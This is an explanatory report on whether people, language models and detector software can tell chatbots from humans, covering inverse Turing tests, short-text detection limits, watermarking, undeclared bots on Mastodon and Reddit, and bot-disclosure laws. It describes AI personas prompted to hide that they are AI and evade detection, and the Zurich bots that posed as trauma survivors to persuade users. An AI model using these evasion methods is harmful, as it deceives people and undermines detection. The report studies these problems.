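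GPT-4's results have a simpler explanation. It tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI answer or the human one, which helped with the first task and hurt with the second. It also tended to choose whichever answer came first, roughly three times in four when looking for the AI. GPT-5 did not have this problem. Judging its own model's writing may have helped GPT-5, but GPT-4 was also judging its own model's writing and still did worse than people.

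### What judges say about their own method

Many studies of Turing tests ask judges for their reasons, so it matters whether those reasons match what the judges did. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to label which of the twelve features each written explanation mentioned and whether the judge took each feature as a sign of a person or a machine. Two researchers checked a tenth of the explanations by hand and largely agreed. The team then compared the stated reasons with the weights that best predicted the judges' choices, with both on a scale from −1 to 1.

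People who judged GPT-4's answers scored about 0.63, so as a group they described their method fairly well. GPT-4 itself scored between 0.1 and 0.2. GPT-5 scored about 0.3, although it was the best judge in the experiment. It usually named features it did use, but got the direction of some wrong. For example, it listed detailed, readable and analytical answers as signs of an AI, but treated those qualities as signs of a person when making its choices.

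A language model's explanation of why a chat partner seems human is therefore poor evidence of how the model reached its verdict, even when that verdict is right. The human figure applies to average reasons across a large crowd, and individual judges may be less accurate about their own reasons.

### The same question in real chats

Zhao and colleagues did not tell the models to write like people. A persona prompt directly targets the clues that remained in GPT-5's answers, which were neat punctuation and a lack of typos. The answers were also complete and correct responses to a set question, whereas a bot with a low-effort persona can reply "no idea" and leave little text to measure.

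*Inverse Turing Bench* tests whether language models can judge such chats, using 557 of Jones and Bergen's three-party games and excluding short ones. The models read both transcripts from each game and had to pick the chat with the human witness. They could not ask their own questions, but the transcripts included those the original judges had asked.

As judges, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9% of games and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%, while the live judges were right in 54.6%. Older and smaller models did much worse. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was right in 48.3% of games and GPT-3.5 in 39.9%, so the weak results from 2024 seem to reflect the models available then. Letting a model reason for longer did not help much. Opus 4.6 gained less than half a percentage point at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly five.

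The averages hide the effect of Jones and Bergen's persona, the introverted 19-year-old who writes a few words at a time.

| Judge | Accuracy without the persona | Accuracy with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| The live human judges | 69% | 40% |

ELIZA, which both judges caught every time, slightly raises the accuracy figures in the first column. Without its roughly sixty games, Opus 4.6 would still be right about 95% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 92%. The persona games come only from GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, but those models were not hard to catch without the persona.

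Over 271 persona games, an accuracy of 59% is slightly better than guessing. The persona lowered accuracy by close to thirty points or more for both the models and the live judges. The models started higher, so they fell to slightly above chance, while the live judges fell well below it. The models did not share the live judges' strong tendency to pick the persona over a real person as the human.

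The persona made it harder to identify the source of the messages but did not remove the information needed to do so. GPTZero, a commercial detector, kept its accuracy on these chats and was right in 89% of all games. A small neural network trained on labelled games was right in 78%, though it also read the judges' messages, which may have contained hints such as an accusation. A program that only counted how often witnesses used each word was right in 47%. Vocabulary was therefore a poor guide, and the difference between machines and humans had more to do with word order. No detailed list of the clues that misled each judge has been published, because developers could use one to tune models to the test.

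Longer chats did not steadily raise accuracy for the people or the models. The model judges may have had an advantage because they were newer than the AI witnesses and may have seen text by those witnesses in training. The task could be harder for a model judging another from around the same time.

### Seven chatbots that took almost everyone for human

In October 2026, news sites reported a much worse result. According to Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. The original study, *When machines judge humanness*, comes from a group at Paris Cité University. The judges were ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, and one model each from Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Meta. Each judge questioned one hidden participant at a time, asking up to ten questions before giving a verdict and a probability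 that the participant was human.

The hidden participants were 20 members of the research group and the seven models themselves. The models played under either a minimal prompt, which told them to hide that they were AI and sound human, or a detailed one. Müller (2026) reports in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* that the detailed prompt asked for a consistent personality, short and varied answers, occasional small errors and a reserved manner.

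Müller describes the result as three correct identifications in 238 tests, but that total includes tests with people, where there was no AI to find. The numbers fit a design in which each of the seven judges met all 20 people, making 140 tests, and all seven models under both prompts, making 98. The judges caught the AI in 3 of the 49 AI tests with the minimal prompt and none of the 49 with the detailed one, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. The low-effort instructions can't be the main reason for the failure, because the judges missed nearly every AI without them.

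A strong leaning towards "human" probably explains much of it. The judges gave the real people an average probability of 78% of being human, so they seem to have rarely suspected anyone. If they had called nine in ten of the people human (an invented figure), they would have been right in 129 of the 238 tests, or 54%, despite catching only 3% of the machines. Zhao and colleagues' paired format rules out this error.

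But a leaning can't explain why the judges gave the AI participants a higher average probability of being human, 88%. They must also have misread some of the clues. About a quarter of the reasons they gave for their verdicts were about whether the participant's personality seemed authentic, and another quarter were about whether the emotions seemed true. In the few cases where they recognised an AI, they mostly cited the structured and uniform style of its answers. They most often asked about feelings, memories and behaviour. Jones and Bergen's human judges also did badly with questions about human experiences.

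The human participants were researchers, and they may have made the comparison harder by answering so carefully that they wrote more like an assistant than a stranger in a chat game does. Their tests lasted 18.7 minutes on average, and tests across the whole study averaged about seven questions, so they probably spent two or three minutes on each answer. They rated the questions as moderately difficult, 4.65 out of 10.

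GPT-5, which judged well in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, is also newer than most of the seven models in the Paris study. GPT-4 interpreted the clues backwards in the same experiment, so weak results from earlier models are not surprising. The two studies differ in format, instructions to the writers, type of text and judging model, and any of these could have changed the outcome. Giving newer models the Paris transcripts in pairs, one human and one AI, would help to show how much of the failure came from the format.

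Models have strongly favored one answer in other experiments too. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models listened to recorded dialogues and judged whether a person or a machine was speaking. They averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several called most dialogues human, while another usually answered "machine". Sound carries clues that text lacks, so these accuracy figures don't apply to text chats, but the models' tendency to favor one answer resembles that in the Paris study.

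Di Maio and colleagues found that models were also worse judges than people when both took part in the same three-minute group chats. Models from different developers did about equally badly. The models' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, which gave attentive judges a clue, though the models' shortest messages were hard to tell from human ones. People were not very good judges either. They correctly identified 66% of the humans, but half of the participants they called human were models.

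The questions a model asks as a judge depend on its task. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had each of nine language models try to tell a copy of itself from a different model imitating it. These judges used science and logic questions more often than people do in Turing tests. Such questions can work between models because models are expected to answer them. A bot posing as a bored teenager can decline them, and a judge who expects teenagers to decline would learn nothing from the refusal.

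## Detection software on short messages

The commercial detector GPTZero picked the right witness in the recorded three-party games more often than the human or language-model judges did. This is surprising because the makers of such software usually warn against using it on so little text. In a three-party game, though, the software only has to rank two transcripts. Most users need to judge a single text, which requires a cut-off score, and a cut-off that suits long texts can fail badly on short ones.

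### Three kinds of detector

Pangram, another commercial detector, is a classifier trained on texts labelled human or machine. Masrour (2025), in *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?*, gives the example of "delve", which is nearly 15 times as common in AI writing as in human writing. Even so, a fragment such as "a chance to delve into the" could come from either. Masrour's example slightly understates the evidence, since a ratio of 15 to 1 would take a judge from even odds to 94% confidence that the text is AI-written. But a five-word chat message hardly ever contains such a word.

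A predictability detector needs no labelled examples. It runs the text through a language model and records how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) was, given the tokens before it. Machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. GPTZero calls this measure perplexity and also looks at burstiness, the variation between sentences. A five-word message has about seven tokens and no second sentence to compare. The first tokens are little help because they have little or no context, and the rest are often stock phrases, which can even make detection worse. *When Less is More* (2026) improved detection by more than 15% by discarding the most predictable tokens and keeping only 40% of the text.

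A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer builds into a model's output. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in two before each token, and the model favours one half, the "green" list. Software with the key then counts green tokens. Five green tokens in a five-token message are weak evidence, because one unmarked message in 32 would have the same result by chance. The watermark also has little effect when the next word is nearly certain. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a related watermark, and by its formula, moderately unpredictable watermarked text should score at least 3.2 standard deviations above unmarked text after 200 tokens, but the guaranteed gain after seven tokens is only 0.6.

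The EU's AI Act requires developers to make AI output detectable, but the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance, exempts "very short text" from watermarking. The law firm Freshfields takes this to mean text under 200 tokens, which would cover nearly every message in a chat game. When the code was drafted, methods for detecting unmarked text were not considered mature enough to meet the Act's standards.

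### Stated minimum lengths

In 2023 Turnitin, whose software universities use to check essays, raised its minimum length for AI detection from 150 words to 300 because its accuracy improved with more text. *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (Weber-Wulff et al., 2023) lists the minimums for free tools that year, some of which have since changed.

| Detector | Stated minimum |
|---|---|
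| Turnitin | 300 words |
| OpenAI's classifier (2023) | 1,000 characters, or about 180 words |
| GPTZero (free version, 2023) | 250 characters, or about 45 words |
| Pangram | 50 words |
| DetectGPT (2023) | 40 words |
| Content at Scale (2023) | 25 words |

A bot that sends four five-word replies writes 20 words, fewer than any of these minimums. A player in "Human or Not?" could write at most 500 characters, which is enough for some of the tools but not for Turnitin or OpenAI's classifier.

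### Accuracy by length

In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) cut human-written encyclopedia passages, news articles and product reviews, along with passages by two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to between 10 and 200 tokens. They then scored them all with predictability detectors. At each length they set the cut-off to flag about 5% of human passages, so random guessing would catch about 5% of machine passages.

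| Tokens | Caught by log-likelihood (average predictability) | Caught by Binoculars (compares two models) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% |

At 10 tokens, the detector Binoculars flagged 5.9% of the human-written passages in the test, so a judge who starts at even odds should be only 64% confident that a flagged passage is machine-written. At 200 tokens, the judge should be 90% confident in a flag.

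Using one cut-off for every length makes things worse. A detector's score is an average over tokens, and averages of a few tokens vary more, so more human texts cross the line by chance. If the average human score does not depend on length, a cut-off that gives a false-alarm rate α at n₀ tokens gives

false-alarm rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀)),

where Φ is the area under the normal curve up to a point, and z is the point with area 1 − α below it. A 5% rate at 200 tokens becomes 36% at 10 tokens. Janga and Zhan measured 29.4% for Binoculars. The log-likelihood detector went the other way, to 1.0%, because the opening words of any text are hard to predict and make short passages look human. It rarely accuses anyone at that length, but it also catches almost nothing.

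Janga and Zhan recommend that detectors return "not enough text" whenever they can't catch a set share of machine-written passages. When the researchers set that share at 80%, no detector returned a result at any length they tested.

Commercial classifiers did far better in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), which compared human passages from before 2020 with matching ones by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude models. About 160 human passages and about 160 from each model had fewer than 50 words. The table combines the results for these short passages across genres and models. RoBERTa here is an open detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

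| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| RoBERTa | 38% | 24% |

These results show that 30 or 40 words can carry plenty of information about their source, at least when an assistant writes in its usual style. The models had no persona prompt telling them to sound bored or careless, and one of the short AI passages was a model politely declining to write a joke. Jabarian and Imas also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the test texts, which inflates every detector's measured accuracy. When they ran full-length AI passages through a commercial rewriting tool, GPTZero missed between a quarter and three quarters of them, depending on the genre and model, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

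### False alarms on human writers

Detectors wrongly flag some people's writing much more often than others'. Schnell describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Detectors also disagree widely about the same writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested several on academic texts from 2018 to 2022, and their false alarm rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026), one public detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh and generally rated human text as more machine-like than machine text.

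The leading products make fewer such errors on long English texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-alarm rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT, though GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. If that is right, an unfamiliar style causes more errors when the text is short, and chats with strangers often combine the two.

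### One-sentence replies on social media

Replies on social media are closer to chat than essays are. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine language models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and a Reddit politics forum, each in the style of a particular user. They used 250 users from X, 492 from Reddit and 59 clusters of similar accounts from Bluesky, with 20 replies for each. Anyone can download the models, which came from the Apertus, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and one had 70 billion. The researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and machine replies and tested it on replies it had not been trained on.

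When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time on every platform. When they had more material about each user, and in some cases extra training, its accuracy fell to between 75% and 85% for the hardest models to detect. Picking the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. Pagan and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% to 80% after tuning, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with assistant training were easier to detect than versions without it, and the largest model was no harder to detect than the small ones.

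A second classifier, which used only features that people can interpret, showed which of them distinguished machine-written messages from human ones. Toxicity, meaning hostile or insulting language, was a strong clue on all three platforms. On X, the numbers of hashtags and emojis also differed. Tuning largely removed these hashtag and emoji differences, and average word length then became the best clue. Differences in emotional language shrank but did not disappear.

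Tuning also made replies less similar in meaning to what the users had really written. Pagan and colleagues scored each reply's similarity, with 1 for an identical meaning and about 0 for an unrelated one.

| Platform | Description of the user only | Most human-looking of 20 | Closest in meaning of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

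The candidate reply that looked most human was also the closest in meaning to the user's own reply only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The models could produce replies that resembled the user's in content or style, but seldom in both. This matters to researchers who want to simulate particular people, but much less to a bot in a chat game. The bot has no real person's opinion to reproduce, so vagueness doesn't hurt a reply such as "lol true".

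Like Zhang and colleagues' classifier, this one was trained on the same models it had to detect, and those models are small and old by current standards. *When Detection Fails* (2025) describes a cheaply retrained model whose social media posts were "virtually undetectable" in a realistic setting, where a detector may not have been trained on that model's text. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that longer messages were easier to detect, and that messages were harder to detect when the model was given the conversation. Chat replies are usually short and written in context, so they are hard to detect for both reasons.

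### Large samples and whole accounts

Software weighs its clues the same way every time, and its developers know the source of every training text. People rarely have either advantage, and they can miss information that is there, as Zhao and colleagues showed with pairs of story answers. But even a very weak detector becomes useful on a large collection, because the question changes from who wrote a message to what share of the messages came from machines. That share can be estimated as

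share = (rate of flags − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

At 10 tokens, Binoculars catches 10.5% of machine-written messages and falsely flags 5.9% of human ones. If it flags 8% of 100,000 messages, about 46% of the 100,000 came from machines, give or take four points, though a flag on any one message would still be weak evidence. The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate for this kind of message were 7%, the machine share would be 29%. An error of that size is quite possible, since Janga and Zhan found that a single cut-off at 50 tokens flagged 13.2% of human encyclopedia passages but only 0.8% of human news passages.

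*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measures false alarms by running two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, or 0.3%, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. A flag from both is therefore much stronger evidence of AI writing than a flag from one. On AI pages, though, the detectors tended to catch and miss the same ones.

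Researchers can also pool messages from a single account. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) scores every post by a user with two detectors, then feeds the average, spread, extremes and share of high scores into a program that classifies the account. This helps, but many short messages give less evidence than one long text of the same total length. By Janga and Zhan's formula, the log-likelihood detector needs about 1,100 tokens in 200-token passages to catch 80% of machine text at a 5% false-alarm rate. It needs about 6,000 tokens in 10-token passages, or 600 passages, because each new message starts without earlier words to predict from. Binoculars would probably need only several dozen messages. Both estimates assume that messages are independent.

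Pooling messages can't correct a detector that mistakes a non-native speaker's style for a machine's. An account may also change hands or alternate between a person and a program. To catch this, software described in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) looks for sudden changes of style in an account's history. *When Detection Fails* recommends adding evidence from outside the text, such as how often an account posts and whether it acts together with other accounts. A judge in a five-minute game has neither the account's history nor this outside evidence.

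### Asking instead of reading

A detector can also ask questions. *Bot or Human?* (2023) proposed FLAIR, a test that tries to identify a bot with a single question. Some of its questions are easy for people but hard for bots, while others are so hard for people that a correct answer reveals a bot. The approach worked in the paper's experiments, though some types of question worked better than others.

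Both kinds of question have since become less reliable, because models have improved and a bot can pretend not to know the answer, as Jones and Bergen's persona did. Recent evidence is limited and comes from human judges rather than software. In the Finnish test and in Jones and Bergen's three-party games, judges did best when they tested the weaknesses of language models, but they rarely did.

Other questions are easier for a bot to answer. *RealityTest* (2026) describes, among other types, direct questions such as "Are you AI or human?" and questions about the partner's life, feelings or background. A bot with a persona can give false answers to both.

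FLAIR was designed for online services, which can turn away anyone who replies "idk lol" instead of answering the question. A judge in a chat game doesn't have that advantage and has to allow for people who just don't feel like answering.

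## Undeclared bots in ordinary online conversation

Players of a Turing-style game know that some of their partners are machines, but people arguing on a forum usually have no such warning and no reason to ask trick questions. Two experiments came closer to the forum situation, one with students on a private social network who knew that some accounts were bots, and one with members of a public Reddit forum who did not. Neither research team used low-effort replies.

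### Thirty bots on a private network

For *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) set up their own server for Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. They created 30 bots by giving ten personas to each of three language models (GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2). Most of the personas imitated fake accounts from real political campaigns. Twice a day the researchers posted a news item about world politics, and bots and people replied. The bots had to relate the news to everyday life in under 280 characters, so their replies were short but made claims a reader could question.

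The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* reports on 26 students who each took part in one or two of three four-day rounds. They knew that bots were present but not how many. On 36 survey forms, they ticked the accounts they thought were bots, and their judgements were wrong 58% of the time.

That makes the students sound worse than they were. The figures for the separate models imply that about 71% of the accounts on the forms were bots, and that the students ticked about 23% of the bots and 9% of the people. This gives a d′ of about 0.6. They had some skill but rarely accused anyone, and the form counted every account they had no opinion about as human. Ticking every box would have been right 71% of the time. (Radivojevic and colleagues report a false negative rate of 55%, but that is the share of all judgements that were missed bots. The students missed about 77% of the bots.)

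The human accounts were also unusual because each student had to play a persona from the same instructions as a bot. The students said they suspected accounts that repeated the same rigid structure in perfect grammar or overused emojis and hashtags. How often they suspected an account depended much more on its persona than on its model. Radivojevic and colleagues suggest that personas with a history of spreading misinformation are also good at passing as human. But the persona that students caught most easily was based on the false names Donald Trump used to plant stories about himself, which had also deceived people.

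### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary users.

The team randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the first, the model received only the post. In the second, it also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote sixteen replies, a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The reply went up after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

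*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, reports that 17% of comments earned a delta with the first method, 18% with the second and 9% with the third, compared with 3% for ordinary comments. These rates cover 478 of the 1,061 posts because the team excluded posts that had since been deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%.

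According to the summary, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than a judge's verdict, because nobody asked the users whether they suspected AI, and a reader with doubts could have moved on without mentioning them. The deltas show that many posters took the arguments seriously, but not that they considered who wrote them.

The comments gave readers plenty of text to judge. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them from an archive that the moderators released. The median length was 226 words, more than ten times what Jones and Bergen's five-word persona would write in a whole game. About 43% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession or a past trauma, and 75% cited outside sources. Earlier research on the forum found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority. Readers could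 in principle have noticed this difference, though the human figures come from separate studies and a language model labelled the bots' comments.

A low-effort bot would have failed here, because the forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of the opinion, and "idk lol" does not. The bots fitted in by writing what the forum expects of a good member, just as the curt teenager fitted in by writing what people expect in chats full of small talk.

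The ethical dispute is about whether researchers may deceive people to see how they behave when they suspect nothing. The team argued that earlier persuasion studies relied on paid participants who knew researchers were watching. The university's ethics committee had approved the project, and the team told the moderators about it in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators made it public on 26 April. Members objected that nobody had asked for their consent and that the bots had profiled them and used false identities. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, bots posed as rape survivors and as Black people opposed to Black Lives Matter.

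Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. The moderators asked the university to stop publication, arguing that it would encourage similar experiments, and the team decided not to publish. Some members also questioned the method, since the researchers could not be sure that the users they were persuading were people.

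### One flagged account in ten

Suppose members of a forum start looking for bots and are as good at it as players of "Human or Not?", who caught 60% of bots and wrongly flagged 27% of people. If 50 of the forum's 1,000 accounts are bots, the members will flag 30 of the bots and about 257 of the 950 people. Only about one in ten of the flagged accounts will be bots.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by 60/27, or about 2.2, which raises them from 1:19 to about 2.2:19. In a game where half the partners are bots, the same flag would be right 69% of the time. On the forum, someone who assumed every account was human would be right about 95% of the time, while these judges would be right about 72%.

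Being more cautious about calling someone a bot helps little. Under the standard signal detection model, judges with this sensitivity (d′ of 0.87) could make half their flags correct only by wrongly accusing no more than about one human in 5,000, and they would then catch about 0.4% of the bots. The exact figures depend on the model's assumption of bell curves, but weak judges can't avoid the problem by demanding stronger evidence.

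Several judges can do better together. If four people judged an account independently and all flagged it, the chance that it is a bot would be 56%, though all four would flag only 13% of bots. Real judges share the same rules of thumb, so four flags from them are weaker evidence than that. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines how r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community, pools judgements about suspected AI media, including when the crowd gets it wrong.

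### People accused of being bots

Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected English replies on Twitter from 2007 to 2022 and found about nine million that accused someone of being a bot. In 309,107 of them, the writer accused the other user directly, in words such as "you're a bot".

Up to 2016, the words most closely associated with "bot" in these replies included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". In the early years, the accused had often repeated themselves or sent stock greetings. In 2021, most of the largest groups of accusations arose in political arguments. Among pairs of American users whose politics the researchers could estimate, most accusations came from users on the left and were aimed at users on the right.

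Assenmacher and colleagues checked the accusations with Botometer, a free service that scored how automated a Twitter account looked, based on about a thousand features such as its posting times and its network. They scored 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused, and more of them looked human than automated. From 2017, the number of accusers was almost unrelated to the score (a correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.23 before). Botometer makes mistakes, and it can't score accounts that Twitter has already removed, so some of the most obvious bots may be missing. Even so, many of the accusations were probably false, and some may not have been meant literally.

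People's private suspicions look more reasonable. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, studied 1.18 million checks people ran on Botometer between September 2020 and June 2023, after removing bulk and automated requests. The accounts they checked were typically older than the average active account (median 1,418 days against 728) and had about four times as many followers. Names ending in a long string of digits, the popular stereotype of a bot, were only slightly more common among them (9.6% against 8.8%). People tended to check accounts when the accounts were posting heavily, which suggests they were reacting to behaviour.

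Accounts that drew suspicion from many people had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. This seems to contradict the result for public accusations, but people have less reason to run a private check on somebody they merely dislike, because it doesn't hurt an opponent. Users could also tell Botometer what they thought an account was, and 3,528 of the 5,710 responses (62%) said "human". Many of the explanations were claims in the first person, so some of these users were probably vouching for their own accounts, and the 62% can't be taken as the share of suspicions that were false.

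### How the field differs from the games

Suspicion probably matters most in whether people detect undeclared bots. Players of "Human or Not?" caught nearly twice the share of bots that Yan and colleagues' participants did, with about the same rate of false alarms. The participants in that study were working on a task and, like the student who argued with MGonz in 1989, were not looking for bots, though the game and the study differ in other ways too. News can raise suspicion without adding evidence about a particular account. Botometer checks rose most sharply in 2022, when Elon Musk was disputing the number of bots on Twitter.

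A wrong guess in a game has no consequences, but accusing a real person on a forum is an insult, so polite members may keep quiet and miss more bots. In a political quarrel, people may intend the insult, which produces more false accusations. A bot is also harder to catch when its owner has more at stake. The Zurich team chose each comment from sixteen drafts, whereas a game bot had to answer within seconds.

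Longer contact should make bots easier to spot, but only if people make use of it. The bots on Mastodon had no memory of earlier conversations, yet students missed most of them after four days. In *The Collective Turing Test*, readers shown two Reddit-style discussions failed to pick the human one 39% of the time, and longer threads made no significant difference. The Zurich bots posted 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so a poster usually saw one comment from a given account. Each account averaged about twenty comments with a claimed identity. A suspicious reader could have checked that history for contradictions, but someone answering a single comment had no reason to.

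Shared background helps judges when they can ask about something the bot could not know, as the pupils in DoppelBot learned to do. The students on Mastodon couldn't do this, because they were all playing invented characters. On r/changemyview, some bots had the advantage instead, because they had a profile of the poster, who knew nothing true about them. The profiles hardly changed the share of deltas (18% against 17%), so a bot may not need them to seem like a credible stranger.

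### What the law requires of a bot

Where people obeyed a rule that bots must identify themselves, nobody would have to judge whether they were talking to one. The EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Exceptions cover cases where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant person, and some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the company SAIG.

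Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the duty also covers AI agents that can deal with people in the course of their work, such as by handling correspondence. The article that imposes the duty has no exception for games. A company could warn players that some partners are bots, but the text doesn't make clear whether that is enough when players can't tell which ones are.

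The Act also requires AI output to be detectable, but this does little in a chat because very short text is exempt. Anyone who uses AI to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

California's bot law is much narrower. It defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the posts do not come from a person, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, makes it unlawful to use a bot to talk to someone in California only if the user intends to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and so encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A bot that poses as a bored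 teenager for fun is therefore legal under this section, and one that argues about teachers' pay probably is too. A bill to amend the law, AB 410, stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan.

Neither rule stops a bot whose owner is willing to lie. The rules give authorities grounds to punish the owner, but only after someone finds the bot. Companies that sell access to models can also cut off customers who break their terms, which in OpenAI's case require disclosure. But they can't cut off someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. Labels may even help owners who don't disclose their bots. Elmas describes an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) in which labelling some content as AI-generated made the unlabelled content nearby seem more authentic.

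### Proving that a person is there

Websites have long tried to keep bots out with CAPTCHAs, tasks such as reading distorted letters that are meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining CAPTCHA* that software now passes these tests faster than people do, so passing one is no longer good evidence that a user is human.

Brenner, who worked on the Mastodon experiment, wants platforms to validate accounts, alongside education and national legislation. A platform could ask for an identity document, or for a credential from a trusted body that confirms the holder is human without identifying them. These are much harder to fake than a writing style, and a bot can't pass the check by being evasive. Such checks disadvantage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those who discuss abuse or illness online.

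An identity check shows that a person opened an account, but not whether that person writes its messages. The researchers behind the Zurich accounts could have shown their passports and then posted the same comments. A limit of one account per person would still have made the experiment harder, because the team used more than thirty accounts and would have needed a different person for each.
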